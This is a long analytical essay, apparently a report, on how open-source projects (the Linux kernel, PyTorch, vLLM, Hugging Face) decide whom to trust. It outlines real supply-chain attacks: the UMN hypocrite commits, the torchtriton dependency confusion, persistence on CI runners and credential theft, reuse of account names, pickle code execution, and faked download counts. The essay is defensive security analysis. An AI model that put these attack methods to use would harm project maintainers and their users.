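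Readers of LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) argued about how serious the offence was. René Mayrhofer, one of the four who had complained, wrote that wasted time is a harm too, and that a research group can't decide for itself whether its experiment on people is ethical. Another reader thought comparisons with medical experiments were absurd, because employers routinely send staff fake phishing emails without asking them first. Someone replied that a senior person has authorised those tests and the staff have accepted the terms. That distinction seems right, and the researchers could have asked Torvalds or the advisory board for permission without warning the individual reviewers.

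The same readers disagreed about the ban. One objected that Kroah-Hartman had acted alone and had assumed the April patches were malicious before he knew whether they were. Others thought a project should remove anything suspicious before investigating it. A temporary ban was reasonable after the earlier deception, although it also affected people at the university who had nothing to do with either set of patches.

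### What the audit found

The advisory board published its report on 5 May 2021, about two weeks after the ban. According to Kernel Recipes, 95 developers re-reviewed 435 commits from the university, but an LWN reader counted 85 names in the report. Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal* gives the results.

| Result of the second review | Commits |
|---|---|
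| Correct | 349 |
| Incorrect and still in need of a fix | 39 |
| Already corrected by a later commit | 25 |
| No longer relevant | 12 |
| Made before the research group existed | 9 |
| Removed at the author's request | 1 |

The audit looked for contributions by known names and addresses, which left a gap. In the University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021), the team pointed out that a visiting student had sent four more patches from a private address. Kernel maintainers had accepted none of them.

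TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches* reports the board's conclusion that review had "worked as intended". That conclusion is generous, because maintainers rejected all three harmful patches but, according to LWN's account, not always because of the hidden bug. A maintainer who rejects a patch as pointless has kept the flaw out by luck, and might accept a better disguised version.

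The researchers' claim was no better supported. Three patches to one project, with no ordinary patches for comparison, can't show how often deliberate flaws get through. Their defence also undercut their finding, because if maintainers stopped all the bad patches, the experiment did not demonstrate that hypocrite commits succeed.

The audit is better evidence about code review than the experiment that led to it. Of the 435 commits, 64 (about 15%) were wrong or had needed a later correction. All 64 came from well-meaning contributors and had passed review before entering the kernel. Many of these errors were probably minor, and patches written to fix problems found by automated tools may be worse than average, so the figure doesn't apply to the kernel as a whole. Still, reviewers who miss honest mistakes at this rate will miss some deliberate ones.

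The board asked the university to have experienced people check its patches before sending them, and proposed written advice for researchers. The kernel's documentation, *The Linux Kernel*, now includes Researcher Guidelines, which require anyone who experiments on developers' behaviour to get those developers' explicit agreement.

### Maintainers removed because of their employers

On 18 October 2024 Kroah-Hartman sent a patch that deleted about a dozen entries from the MAINTAINERS file, most of them with Russian email addresses. He explained only that "various compliance requirements" made the removals necessary and that the people could return if they provided sufficient documentation. Torvalds merged the patch within days.

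Nobody accused the maintainers of sending bad code. Several developers asked which requirements the patch referred to, and one proposed reverting it. Torvalds replied on 23 October that he would not revert it, that Russian troll factories were behind many of the complaints, and that as a Finn he was not going to support Russian aggression. Serge Semin, one of those removed and a volunteer who had maintained several drivers, wrote in a farewell message that he had asked a senior maintainer for the reason and had not received one.

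James Bottomley, another senior kernel developer, gave the reason a day after Torvalds's reply. He apologised for how the project had handled the matter and summarised its legal advice. Under that advice, people could not be in the MAINTAINERS file if their employer was on the US Treasury's list of sanctioned parties or was owned by a company on it. Much of the kernel's infrastructure and many of its maintainers are in the United States, so the project could not ignore US law. Bottomley hoped that the removals would satisfy the Treasury and that the project would not also have to remove the developers' code. In January 2025 the Linux Foundation published guidance on sanctions for all its projects.

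The legal argument is hard to fault, and a volunteer project is in no position to challenge the Treasury over it. The objections to the procedure are much stronger. If the original patch had included Bottomley's two or three sentences, the affected people could have checked whether the rule applied to them. Because it didn't, many observers concluded that the project was removing people for being Russian. The stated rule concerns employers, and some Russian developers who worked for companies outside Russia kept their entries.

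The removals used a different basis for trust from the key-signing rules, which tell signers to ignore government documents and go by shared work. A good record did not protect the Russian maintainers. There is a security argument for considering employers, because a government can pressure a company, and the company can pressure its staff, however honest they have been so far. But the kernel project did not give that reason, and the removals were not designed to address that risk. The removed maintainers' code stayed in the kernel, and the drivers they knew best lost an experienced reviewer.

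### Hellwig, Martin and the Rust code

Nearly all kernel code is written in C. Rust is a programming language that prevents many of the memory errors that cause security flaws in C code. Torvalds accepted Rust into the kernel in 2022 as an experiment. In January 2025 Abdiel Janulgue proposed code that would let Rust drivers use the kernel's DMA functions, which allow a device to read and write memory directly. A planned Rust driver for Nvidia's graphics chips was among the drivers that needed these functions.

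Christoph Hellwig, who maintained the Linux kernel's DMA functions, refused to accept Rust code that called them. The new code was in a separate directory and left his C code alone. Its supporters offered to maintain it themselves, but Hellwig did not want another maintainer. He argued that a codebase in two languages would become impossible to maintain, and called its spread a "cancer", adding that he did not mean Rust itself. His concern is real. When a C function changes, someone has to repair the Rust code that calls it, and a maintainer who doesn't know Rust depends on others keeping their promise to do so.

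Hector Martin led Asahi Linux, which brings Linux to Apple's computers and relies on Rust for its graphics driver. In early February he urged the Rust developers to bypass Hellwig and send the code to Torvalds. He had also been criticising kernel maintainers on social media, and asked on the mailing list what would work if shaming people on social media did not. Torvalds answered that "social media brigading" made him want nothing to do with Martin's approach, and suggested that the problem might be Martin. Martin stepped down as a kernel maintainer the next day and as leader of Asahi Linux a week later.

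Torvalds had rebuked Martin without settling the argument about the code, but on 20 February he settled it, mostly in the Rust developers' favour. He told Hellwig that no maintainer had to accept Rust in their own area or pay attention to it, but that those who ignored it had no say over it. He added that the patch used the DMA code without changing it, and that maintainers could not decide who used their code. Hellwig handed his DMA role to Marek Szyprowski within days, and the Rust code went into the kernel that spring.

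In December 2025 the leading maintainers agreed at their annual summit that Rust was no longer an experiment. Hellwig gave up one role but stayed in kernel development. In November 2026 LWN (2026) reported that he had announced a new storage system after working on it for a year and a half.

### Telling pressure from manipulation

In both Martin's campaign and the 2022 complaints to Collin, people publicly told a maintainer that he was holding up useful work. Nobody has suggested that Martin was trying to plant a backdoor, and the cases are easiest to tell apart because he was well known and had published code for years. A contributor's record is a poor general test, however, because Jia Tan also had one by the end, and many honest users have none.

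Maintainers can judge a request more easily than the sincerity of the people making it. They can ask what would happen if they granted the request and those people turned out to be dishonest. The Rust developers wanted the project to merge code that anyone could read and other experienced developers had examined. If Martin had secretly been malicious, reviewers could still have checked the code. Kumar and Ens wanted Collin to give someone else authority, which would have left Collin with less chance to check anything. Requests for authority, haste or less scrutiny deserve suspicion even when they come from pleasant people with good arguments.

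This test would not have caught the Minnesota patches, because their submitters requested nothing unusual and the danger was in the code. Reviewers also can't easily infer intent from quality. One LWN reader remarked that the university's good-faith patches of 2021 were so poor that nobody could tell them from malicious ones.

Projects can also be too quick to dismiss complaints as manipulation. Some of the complaints about the Russian removals may well have come from troll accounts, as Torvalds thought, but they raised a legitimate question that Semin had already asked privately. Dismissing a complaint as manipulation lets a maintainer avoid answering it. It is safer to answer the question and still refuse the request, roughly as Bottomley did.

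It also matters whether the person under pressure has anyone to turn to. Hellwig's dispute went to Torvalds, who took two weeks over it and listened to other maintainers. When Hellwig stepped down, a colleague with long experience of the same code took over. Collin had neither a superior nor a fellow maintainer to turn to.

Until recently, the kernel project had no written plan for losing Torvalds. LinuxBot's *2025 Maintainers Summit development process discussions*, a repost of an LWN summary, mentions that the summit worked on one. The project adopted it in early 2026. If Torvalds can no longer do the job and has not arranged a handover, the maintainers from the latest summit and the advisory board meet to decide what to do, so an impostor would have to persuade a group of people who know each other.

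### What machine learning projects can take from this

Machine learning libraries could fairly easily adopt the kernel's signed merge requests. They mostly rely on GitHub accounts to identify who is requesting a merge, so anyone who steals an account gains its owner's full authority. The kernel's administrators assume that their own servers may be compromised, so they want a signature that an attacker could not produce with access to the server alone. Signed requests protect only the source code, not the compiled packages.

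Sign-off lines may become more useful as AI writes more of the code. Under the kernel's rules, an AI agent may not sign off a patch, so a person has to take responsibility for it. LWN calls the terms for accepting AI-written contributions one of the dominant themes of 2026.

The kernel's supply of reviewers is harder to copy, though the largest machine learning projects are closer to it than one might expect. The Minnesota audit covered 435 commits, or about five for each of the 95 developers. The same audit would give vLLM's 61 committers about seven each. But a small library with one or two maintainers would be in the position of Collin, who took two months to check Jia Tan's work. Brauner (2021) wrote that even in the kernel, the quality and quantity of review can differ vastly between subsystems. His comment appeared in *Rethinking the acceptance policy for "trivial" patches*, a mailing-list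 discussion that began on the day of the ban.

The kernel also has a longer release cycle than vLLM, which releases every two weeks. New features enter the kernel during a window of about two weeks, and developers then spend six to ten weeks mostly fixing problems before the release. It took 34 days to discover the xz backdoor. After that long, a flaw merged into the kernel would normally still be in test versions, while vLLM would probably have shipped it at least once.

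Sanctions could affect machine learning projects in the same way. PyTorch and vLLM both belong to a foundation under the Linux Foundation, so the US rules that Bottomley described apply to them too. Chinese companies employ many of the people who work on these libraries. If the Treasury put one of those companies on its sanctions list, the projects might have to remove maintainers who had done nothing wrong, and would need other reviewers who understood the code.

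## PyTorch's rules for merging and the attacks that went around them

The Linux kernel relies on maintainers who mostly know each other to pass good changes up to Torvalds. PyTorch has a similar hierarchy, but a bot merges a change after checking that someone on a published list has approved it. In December 2022 an attacker reached PyTorch's users without proposing any change to its code, and in 2023 two researchers gained access to its build machines with the help of a typo fix. No reviewer approved harmful code in either case, so more careful reviewing would not have helped.

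### Who decides what goes into PyTorch

PyTorch consists of modules, such as the code that spreads training over many machines, and each module has maintainers who review and approve changes to it. Core maintainers oversee the whole project, can veto any module's decision, and administer the GitHub organisation that hosts the code. When they can't agree, a lead core maintainer decides. Under the governance rules published with PyTorch 2.2, three quarters of the core maintainers can remove the lead, and anyone in the community can propose removing another maintainer. The June 2026 list of maintainers still follows this structure.

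Soumith Chintala, PyTorch's lead core maintainer, announced in *Leaving Meta and PyTorch* (2025) that he was leaving both the project and Meta, where it began. On 2 May 2026, the core maintainers voted for Alban Desmaison to succeed him, according to PyTorch's *Lead Core Maintainer Change*. The voters knew Desmaison's work because he was already a core maintainer and looked after several modules, including builds and CI. Chintala could not have handed the role to a persuasive newcomer on his own, the way Collin could at xz.

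Maintainers hold their positions as individuals. PyTorch reserves no seats for companies, and a maintainer who changes jobs keeps the role. When Desmaison and Piotr Bialecki of Nvidia became core maintainers, PyTorch reminded its developers that membership "survives employment". One company can still employ most of the core maintainers. By the affiliations in that announcement, five of the seven then worked at Meta. The rule is fair to individuals, but because nobody has to reconsider a maintainer's authority after a job change, the project has no routine check on whether a new employer might put pressure on them.

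### The list of approvers and the bot

Once, only Meta employees could complete a merge, because merges ran through the company's internal systems. The merge-rules file began as an exception to this process. PyTorch's *Add GitHub merge rules* listed three groups of folders whose changes could go into the main code on GitHub first, and the people who could approve them. Changes to CI settings needed approval from one of two named people.

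The file later grew to cover the whole project. Each rule lists a set of files, the people who may approve changes to them and the tests that must pass. When PyTorch's *Move merge rules to yaml* converted the file to YAML, four core maintainers could approve a change to any file.

PyTorch's *Governance process been actualized* made this file the authoritative list of maintainers because the file grants the permissions. PyTorch's web page marks dozens of former maintainers as emeritus, but that label alone doesn't stop an account from approving changes. When a maintainer leaves, someone also has to remove their name from the file, or a thief who took over the idle account could use it to approve changes.

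To merge a change, a listed person approves it and someone posts a merge command as a comment. The bot then checks the approvals against the rules, waits for the required tests and merges the change. According to PyTorch's *Document CI/CD security philosophy*, the project readily gives regular contributors write access to its repository, which saves maintainers from approving each of their test runs, but only the bot and the administrators can change the main branch or the release branches. vLLM's committers, by contrast, receive write access and merge rights together.

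The bot also checks whether the author added anything while the merge was pending, a check introduced in PyTorch's *Add additional checks*. Without this check, a contributor could get approval for a harmless version and have the bot merge a different one.

PyTorch's *Bot commands*, last updated in August 2022, describes a force option that lets maintainers merge a change "without checking anything" as long as they state a reason for later audit. A project of this size probably needs such an option because tests often fail for reasons unrelated to the change, but the stated reason is a safeguard only if somebody reads it.

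Rules based on file locations restrict who can approve an edit to a given file, but not what the edited code does. Once a program loads a minor module, that module's code runs with the same access as the rest of PyTorch. PyTorch's *Add merge_rule for "functorch" module* let contributors from outside Meta approve changes to functorch, a set of tools for transforming functions. Its author conceded that the list of files was not exhaustive, because functorch's developers often modify PyTorch's core as well.

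The people who maintain the builds also have more influence than their small share of the code suggests. In the first version of the rules, the CI group's folders included the one that held the rules file, so either of the two CI reviewers could approve a change to the list of approvers.

Reviewers also have many changes to approve. Version 2.13, released in summer 2026, added 3,328 commits from 526 contributors, according to the PyTorch Korea User Group's *PyTorch 2.13 출시 공지*. The bot can confirm that a listed person approved each commit, but not that they read it carefully.

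### Six commits and three votes

The written rules for becoming a Build and CI maintainer have changed little since PyTorch 1.13.1, which already required six commits. Under the May 2026 text, at least one of the six must date from the last six months. Someone then opens a pull request that adds the candidate to a public page and to the merge-rules file. The pull request must stay open for at least two business days, draw no objection from a current maintainer, and receive the three net votes.

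Six commits show that a candidate can write changes that pass review. The commits can be small and easy, and they are not evidence of the candidate's motives.

The recency condition excludes people who have stopped contributing and may no longer know the build system. It would also stop someone who stole a long-idle account from using its old record to gain promotion, but only until they got one new commit merged.

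A public proposal lets anyone who has had a bad experience with the candidate speak up, and it records who supported the promotion. It does little to establish who the candidate is, and PyTorch's written procedure has no equivalent of the kernel's web of trust.

The waiting time is meant to let most contributors see the proposal. Two days is enough to notice a surprising name, but not to examine years of work for a hidden purpose.

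The votes are the strongest part of the procedure. With five active Build and CI maintainers, an attacker would need the support of at least three, and any one of the five could block the promotion. But a maintainer needs a reason to object, and there was none in Jia Tan's early patches. The published descriptions of the bot mention approvals and tests but not votes or waiting times, so maintainers apparently have to check those themselves.

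If a group has fewer than three maintainers, the procedure requires all of them to vote in favour. A sole maintainer would therefore decide alone, as at xz. PyTorch lists only one active maintainer each for linear algebra and multiprocessing, and none for sparse matrices. However, those modules can set their own procedures, and the core maintainers can overrule them.

### How vLLM chooses its committers

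vLLM belongs to the PyTorch Foundation too, but it expects far more work from candidates and gives them broader powers. vLLM sets no fixed minimum. Past committers had submitted roughly 30 substantial pull requests and had given good reviews of about ten from other people. A typical committer has also done at least two larger things, such as writing a design that shaped the project or looking after a subsystem for a long time.

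A candidate's reviews are especially worth examining because a committer's main power is to approve other people's code, and the candidate's own patches are poor evidence of how well they would use that power. PyTorch's written conditions for Build and CI include nothing similar.

vLLM sends committer nominations to a private mailing list, where committers can raise doubts they might not want to post in public. The feedback period lasts two weeks, compared with two days at PyTorch. But an outsider who knows something damaging about the candidate may not hear of the nomination until the new committer's name appears in a public pull request.

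A vLLM committer can approve changes well beyond their own area. The project's rules say that the registered owners of the affected files should review a change, but require only one committer's approval. Lead maintainers can merge trivial or urgent fixes directly and override failed tests that they consider unrelated. An impostor would probably find it harder to become a committer at vLLM than a module maintainer at PyTorch, but could then damage more of the code.

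### A dependency's name on the public registry

PyTorch publishes experimental "nightly" builds of its newest code. In December 2022 the Linux nightly builds depended on a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch distributed from its own package index, not from PyPI. Someone uploaded a different package to PyPI under the same name. Python's standard installer gave priority to the PyPI copy, so people who used it to install a Linux nightly build between 25 and 30 December also received the attacker's package.

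Nobody had proposed a change to PyTorch, so there was nothing for the maintainers to review or for the bot to block. PyTorch's list of dependencies had not changed, but one name on it now led to a different file.

According to PyTorch (2022), the package collected system details, private login keys and up to 1,000 files from the user's home folder, and sent them to an outside server. On a machine learning engineer's computer, those could include the keys to a training cluster. The damage was limited because PyTorch's stable releases did not use the package, and the harmful program ran only if the user's code loaded it. PyTorch did not load it by default.

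Morag's *In-depth Analysis of the PyTorch Dependency Confusion Administered Malware* puts the number of people who downloaded the file in the thousands, though not all of them will have run it. The person responsible claimed to be a security researcher whose work had gone wrong. That may be true, but they could have shown that the package name was available without copying strangers' private keys.

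PyTorch learned of the problem on the afternoon of Friday 30 December. It withdrew the nightly packages that depended on torchtriton, told users to uninstall them, and asked PyPI to delete the false package and hand over the name. It also switched to a dependency called pytorch-triton and registered a dummy package on PyPI so that nobody could repeat the attack. The response was quick and sensible, but it protects only the names that PyTorch has reserved, so someone has to remember to reserve the name of every package that the project later hosts itself.

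### A typo fix and the build machines

Many projects test their code with GitHub Actions, GitHub's CI service, and can attach their own machines to it. PyTorch does this because much of its code needs specialised hardware. The project then has to decide whose code may run on those machines without a maintainer's permission.

In April 2021, GitHub (2021) began holding test runs from first-time contributors until a maintainer approved them. It did this to stop people from abusing the service, and checking newcomers is a reasonable defence against abusers who use an account once and abandon it. That July, GitHub (2021) added settings giving maintainers more control over when new contributors needed approval. Two years later, PyTorch still let anyone who had already had a change accepted run tests without approval.

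John Stawinski and Adnan Khan, two security researchers, took advantage of this in the summer of 2023. They submitted a correction to a typo in PyTorch's documentation, which the project accepted. According to Willison (2024), this made them contributors, so their later pull requests ran without manual approval. Some of the build machines were not reset between jobs, so the researchers could stay on them and collect credentials that other jobs used.

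The typo fix was harmless, and its review was adequate. The weakness was in GitHub's setting, which let the contributors run code on the build machines once a maintainer had approved this trivial correction.

In SecurityWeek's *New Class of CI/CD Attacks Could Have Led to PyTorch Supply Chain*, Stawinski describes being able to upload altered releases to GitHub and Amazon's cloud, and potentially to add code to the main branch. The stolen credentials gave access to more than 93 of the project's repositories, many of them private. Some of the credentials belonged to PyTorch's automated accounts, and the researchers concluded that an intruder could have used one such account to approve another's change, bypassing two-person review.

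The researchers did not test that last possibility. As proof of access, they put Stawinski's name in the title of a PyTorch release without changing its files. It is less clear how many users a real attacker would have reached. They did not report gaining publishing rights on PyPI, where many people get PyTorch, and they did not know who used the copies in Amazon's cloud. Code slipped into the main branch would have reached far more people, but only if nobody had noticed it before the next release.

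Stawinski and Khan reported the problem to Meta's bug bounty programme on 9 August 2023. On 16 October Meta told them it considered the problem mitigated, and they disagreed the same day. Meta paid them $5,000 in December, plus 10% for the delay, and they published their account in January 2024. PyTorch had received a warning earlier in 2023, when another researcher, Marcus Young, gained control of one of its build machines and earned $10,000 for reporting it.

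The recommended fixes were to run each job on its own isolated, temporary machine and to require approval for every outsider's pull request. According to the researchers, PyTorch did not adopt the approval requirement at first but added several other controls.

### What PyTorch has changed

PyTorch 1.13.1 came with a seven-line security policy, *Reporting Security Issues*, that only explained how to report a flaw. The *Security Policy* for version 2.6 has 87 lines, including detailed principles for merging, testing and releasing. The project now requires approval for test runs started by non-members. According to ezyang's account of the process, described below, outsiders' pull requests still waited for a maintainer in May 2026.

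Several of the other principles correspond to what Stawinski and Khan had been able to do. PyTorch's policy is now to keep installable files off GitHub's release pages, because anyone with write access can overwrite them. The project builds releases on fresh machines without reusing results from earlier builds. It also keeps its PyPI publishing credentials out of GitHub's secrets store, which adds a manual step to each release but prevents an intruder on a build machine from finding them there.

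Some test machines still run jobs from unrelated pull requests one after another, because this makes better use of scarce hardware. PyTorch acknowledges that an intruder could get onto one of these machines, and tries to keep anything worth stealing off them. Its policy is also to treat anything that CI builds from a pull request as unsafe to publish.

Regular contributors with write access are exempt from the approval rule, and maintainers grant that access fairly freely. This is much better than the old arrangement, because a maintainer now has to decide to exempt someone, and correcting a typo doesn't earn the exemption automatically. But PyTorch gives regular contributors write access mainly to save work, so someone who made a moderate number of honest contributions could still expect to get it.

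Edward Yang, a long-standing maintainer, has tried to save the same work without relying on the contributor's status. *mergedog* (ezyang, 2026) describes his small tool that takes an approved pull request, starts its tests and uses Anthropic's Claude to sort real failures from spurious ones. In one example, Claude classified all seven failures as unrelated to the proposed change, and Yang agreed and forced the merge. In another, Claude spent about four minutes on a fix to two files, and Yang merged the result instead of sending it back to the contributor, which he expected would take days.

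The tool treats as trusted the exact code a maintainer approved and the text visible on the pull request at that moment. It stops if the author adds anything afterwards. Had PyTorch's test machines worked this way in 2023, an accepted typo fix would have given the people who submitted it no advantage. The tool creates a smaller gap of its own, because it also treats lines Claude adds after the approval as trusted and sends them to the test machines without waiting for a person to review them. Someone still has to order the merge and gets a summary of what Claude did, but may not read every added line.

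### What GitHub has changed

In May 2026, GitHub's documented default still required approval only for first-time contributors' runs. Willison had suggested a button that would approve a single run without approving future ones. The *GitHub Actions Security Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security advice, recommends requiring approval for all outside contributors when a public project runs workflows on its own machines.

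The Apache Software Foundation requires approval by default for everyone who is not a committer. Its data-table project, Iceberg, has since relaxed the rule to cover only first-time contributors who are also new to GitHub. Kevin Liu, who announced the change, said manual approval had slowed contributors and reviewers, and described the risk as minimal. That may be true for a project that tests on disposable machines and keeps no secrets there, but the relaxed rule would be a poor choice for PyTorch. The delay still matters, because GitHub's *Approving workflow runs from forks* tells maintainers to inspect the proposed changes before allowing a run, so somebody has to read the code before any test has shown whether it works.

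GitHub made several other changes in 2026, after a series of attacks on open-source projects:

- On 18 June GitHub (2026) changed its standard tool for fetching code. By default, the tool now refuses to bring an outsider's unreviewed code into certain jobs that have access to the project's credentials.
- On the same day GitHub (2026) opened a public preview of lists that control who can start jobs and which events can trigger them.
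- Also in June, according to GitHub's overview of the changes, it stopped less trusted jobs from altering stored results that other jobs reuse.
- On 28 July GitHub (2026) began to hold runs that it considers potentially malicious until someone with write access approves them.

These changes probably would not have stopped Stawinski and Khan. They used ordinary test runs, which the new fetching rule does not affect. A list of permitted people could have kept them out, but only if PyTorch had set one up. The July hold might have caught them, but nobody outside GitHub can tell, because the company has not disclosed what triggers a hold or how many false alarms it expects (TechRepublic, *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them*, 2026). PyTorch also gives write access so readily that many people could release a held run.

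### How far merge rules can protect a project

PyTorch's merge rules help protect against someone who already has a little authority. A contributor with write access can't put code into the main branch alone, and a module maintainer can't approve changes to files outside the patterns listed for them. Under its release principles, PyTorch also restricts upload jobs to protected branches and builds releases on fresh machines, whereas Jia Tan built xz's release archives himself. A dishonest module maintainer would therefore also need publishing rights to release harmful code that doesn't appear in the public source.

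PyTorch's merge rules do not cover software that its users install from elsewhere. Torchtriton was one example, and PyTorch Lightning is another, since it is a separate project with its own maintainers and accounts. The rules also depend on approvers keeping control of their accounts. Apache's guidance describes the same weakness in approving outsiders' test runs, which does not protect against a stolen committer account.

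## Hugging Face's open uploads, libraries and malware checks

PyTorch's bot normally merges a change only after someone on a published list has approved it. On the Hugging Face Hub, anyone with an account can publish a model or dataset without such approval, and other people can download it immediately. Hugging Face, the company that runs the Hub, also develops libraries such as Transformers, whose maintainers review changes. Someone who loads a model from the Hub with Transformers relies on both the library's maintainers and whoever uploaded the model, often in a single line of code.

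### Reviewed libraries and unreviewed models

Many changes to Transformers come from outsiders, and a maintainer has to approve them before they are merged. The project also has a policy on machine-written pull requests. As in other projects, review doesn't catch every error, and for a long time reviewers missed an accidental one in how Transformers added up gradients during training.

A model on the Hub sits in a repository, a folder of files with a recorded history, owned by one person or organisation. Other users can suggest changes, but the owner can accept or ignore them and can replace any file without asking anyone. The Hub's size makes prior review impractical. Plushcap's *Hugging Face and VirusTotal collaborate to strengthen AI security*, a summary of an October 2025 announcement, reports more than 2.2 million public model and dataset repositories. By July 2026 Hugging Face counted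 over 500,000 public datasets alone.

Open uploads let a small research group release a model on the day it is finished, without first persuading the staff of a larger laboratory to accept it. But nobody at Hugging Face has vouched for the model, so the user has to judge the publisher.

### Names, badges and download counts

Most people first judge a model by its address on the Hugging Face Hub, which consists of the publishing account's name and the model's name. A familiar company's name there is reassuring, but anyone can register an unclaimed account name, including one that looks official.

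Some organisations also have a "verified" badge, which is tied to their email domain. Hugging Face's *Advanced Security* describes the controls available to organisations with a verified domain. In *Organization email domain pending verification*, a reply to KhalidF, apparently from Hugging Face staff, explains that the company reviews the domain before the badge appears. The badge is good evidence that an organisation is not a crude impostor, but it doesn't show that anyone has examined the organisation's models, and plenty of honest researchers publish without one.

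Download counts are weaker still. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the Hub counts requests only for certain files, so that a model split into many pieces isn't counted many times. But it does count repeated downloads by the same user, so the totals have the same weakness as package download counts.

In May 2026, somebody used a plausible name and inflated numbers to spread malware. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a repository that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter and copied its description almost word for word. The main difference was that the copy told users to run a file from the repository. On Windows, the file installed a program that stole saved passwords, login sessions and cryptocurrency wallets.

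The repository reached first place on the Hub's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer, an AI security company, considers those numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names that followed one of two patterns typical of automatic generation. Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it. HiddenLayer also found six repositories under another account, uploaded on 24 April, with nearly the same malicious file. Several used the names of well-known models.

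Nobody knows how many people ran the file, because the inflated count is not a reliable measure of real users. Still, the case shows how easily popularity can be faked on a model hub. The accounts on the Hub only had to change a ranking, which took them less than a day. By comparison, if Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens were sock puppets, whoever operated them spent weeks pressuring one maintainer of xz.

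### Names that change hands

A genuine account name can also pass to a new owner after a developer has started relying on it. In September 2025 Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported that the names of deleted Hugging Face accounts could become available to register again. Software that still referred to a model under the old name would then fetch whatever the new owner had put there.

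The researchers showed that this affected model catalogues run by Google and Microsoft, which listed some models whose original accounts no longer existed. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names vulnerable to the same problem. Google has since begun checking its catalogue daily for models whose original accounts are gone.

This resembles the torchtriton attack on PyTorch, in which a trusted name led to a stranger's package. Users can protect themselves by keeping a private copy of the model or by requesting one exact version, which the Hub identifies by a code computed from its contents and history. A new owner of the name can't reproduce that version, so the download fails instead of delivering a substitute. Both precautions take some discipline, and example code on the Hub usually gives only the model's name.

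### Why opening a model file can run code

The older risk is the file format. For years, PyTorch users have saved weights with pickle, Python's standard method for storing a program's objects. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains that a pickle file is in effect a list of instructions for rebuilding those objects. Loading the file runs the instructions, which can include calls to other Python functions. Someone who expects to load only numbers may therefore run code that the publisher wrote. Other formats carry the same risk, and Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* gives an example from Keras, another machine learning library.

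PyTorch has greatly reduced the danger for people who keep their software up to date. Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, its loading function by default accepts only weights and a few other simple kinds of data. This restriction does not guarantee safety, because in April 2025 PyTorch disclosed a flaw that let a file run code even in the restricted mode of earlier versions.

A file in the safetensors format has a short header listing the name, size and position of each block of weights, followed by the weights themselves. The format has no place for instructions, so a program can read the file without running any code from it. Hugging Face and two other AI organisations paid the security firm Trail of Bits to audit the format's software in 2023, and the auditors found no flaw that would let a file run code.

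Safetensors protects only the weights file in a repository. The fake Privacy Filter would have been just as dangerous with its weights in that format, since the malware came from a separate file that people ran themselves. Even a configuration file can be a risk if the software that reads it has a flaw. Rankiteo, a site that compiles security incidents, lists a critical 2026 flaw in Transformers, CVE-2026-4372, that let a malicious configuration file run code on the machine loading the model.

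### Permission to run a model's own code

Some publishers upload Python code with a new model's weights because Transformers doesn't yet support the model's design. Transformers runs this code only if the user turns on a setting called trust_remote_code. vLLM has a setting with the same name.

The setting's name is accurate, but it is easy to copy the setting from a model's instructions without thinking about it. Turning it on gives the publisher's code the same access as the user's own program. A stranger's contribution to Transformers would need a maintainer's approval to get that access. With this setting, the user is the only reviewer, and most users probably don't read the files.

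The permission also covers later versions of the code unless the user names an exact version. A publisher can release harmless code, wait until people depend on it and then replace it, and users' programs will fetch the new files the next time they load the model. Jia Tan needed two years to get into a position to do this to xz's users, while every publisher on the Hub can do it to their own users from the first day.

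A popular design often stops needing the setting after a while because someone adds the design to Transformers, where maintainers review it. The riskiest time is therefore the first few weeks after a release, when many people are eager to try the model.

### The conversion service

Hugging Face offered a service that converted existing models from pickle to safetensors. An official bot then sent the converted copy to the model's owner as a pull request. By early 2024, the bot had sent more than 40,000 of these pull requests.

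The service had to open a pickle file to convert it. In February 2024, HiddenLayer researchers showed that a malicious file submitted for conversion could run code on the machine doing the work and obtain the credentials of the service's bot. An attacker could then have altered models as they passed through the service, or sent changes to other repositories in the bot's name. HiddenLayer demonstrated the method but did not report any attack that used it.

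The model's owner still had to accept the bot's pull request, but this step gave much less protection than it would have against an unexpected change from a stranger. Owners had good reason to trust an official bot, the proposed file consisted of numbers nobody could read, and the stated purpose was to make the model safer. The stolen credentials of PyTorch's automated accounts had raised a similar problem in 2023.

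Hugging Face's published conversion script now opens PyTorch files in the restricted mode, which is meant to load weights without running any other code. This addresses the cause more directly than checking the bot's pull requests more closely would have.

### How the Hub scans uploads

Since nobody reviews uploads in advance, Hugging Face scans them afterwards. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, a malware scanner examines every file in a repository and runs again after each change. The result appears as a badge next to the file. If any file looks unsafe, visitors to the repository see a warning.

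Several tools contribute to the results:

- ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program, looks for ordinary malware but does not cover attacks that use pickle.
- A second scan lists the outside functions that a pickle file would bring in, and highlights suspicious ones. It reads the instructions without carrying them out.
- Protect AI, a security company, has scanned models with its Guardian product since October 2024. Hugging Face says that it covers pickle, Keras and other formats.
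- JFrog, which sells tools for managing software packages, examines any code it finds in a model file to judge whether it is harmful.
- VirusTotal, a Google service that collects results from many antivirus products, joined in October 2025. The Hub checks files against its database of known malware, and VirusTotal (2025) was also developing a tool that uses language models to explain what a piece of code does.

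In 2025, Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reported 4 million scanned models, counting different versions of the same model separately.

A scan on the Hub informs users but doesn't work as an approval step. Hugging Face advises the owner of a flagged repository to remove the suspicious file, which helps only if the owner uploaded it by mistake. A file with no badge may be waiting for its scan, or the scan may have failed. The wait is only a few minutes, but an automated system that downloads the newest version could fetch the file before the result appears.

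### False alarms and missed files

Code in a model file is often harmless, as Hugging Face notes in explaining why it brought in JFrog. JFrog's scanner tries to reduce false alarms by working out what the code does. JFrog says the Hub's other layers still produce many false alarms. It has an interest in saying so because it sells a competing scanner, but the underlying problem is plausible. A user who has seen several warnings on harmless models will be more inclined to ignore the next one.

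The scanners can also disagree. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* tells customers that Hugging Face may label a model dangerous when JFrog's own product does not, and vice versa. The two apply different definitions, so a disagreement doesn't mean that one of them is broken. Users still have to decide which result to believe, usually with less expertise than either company.

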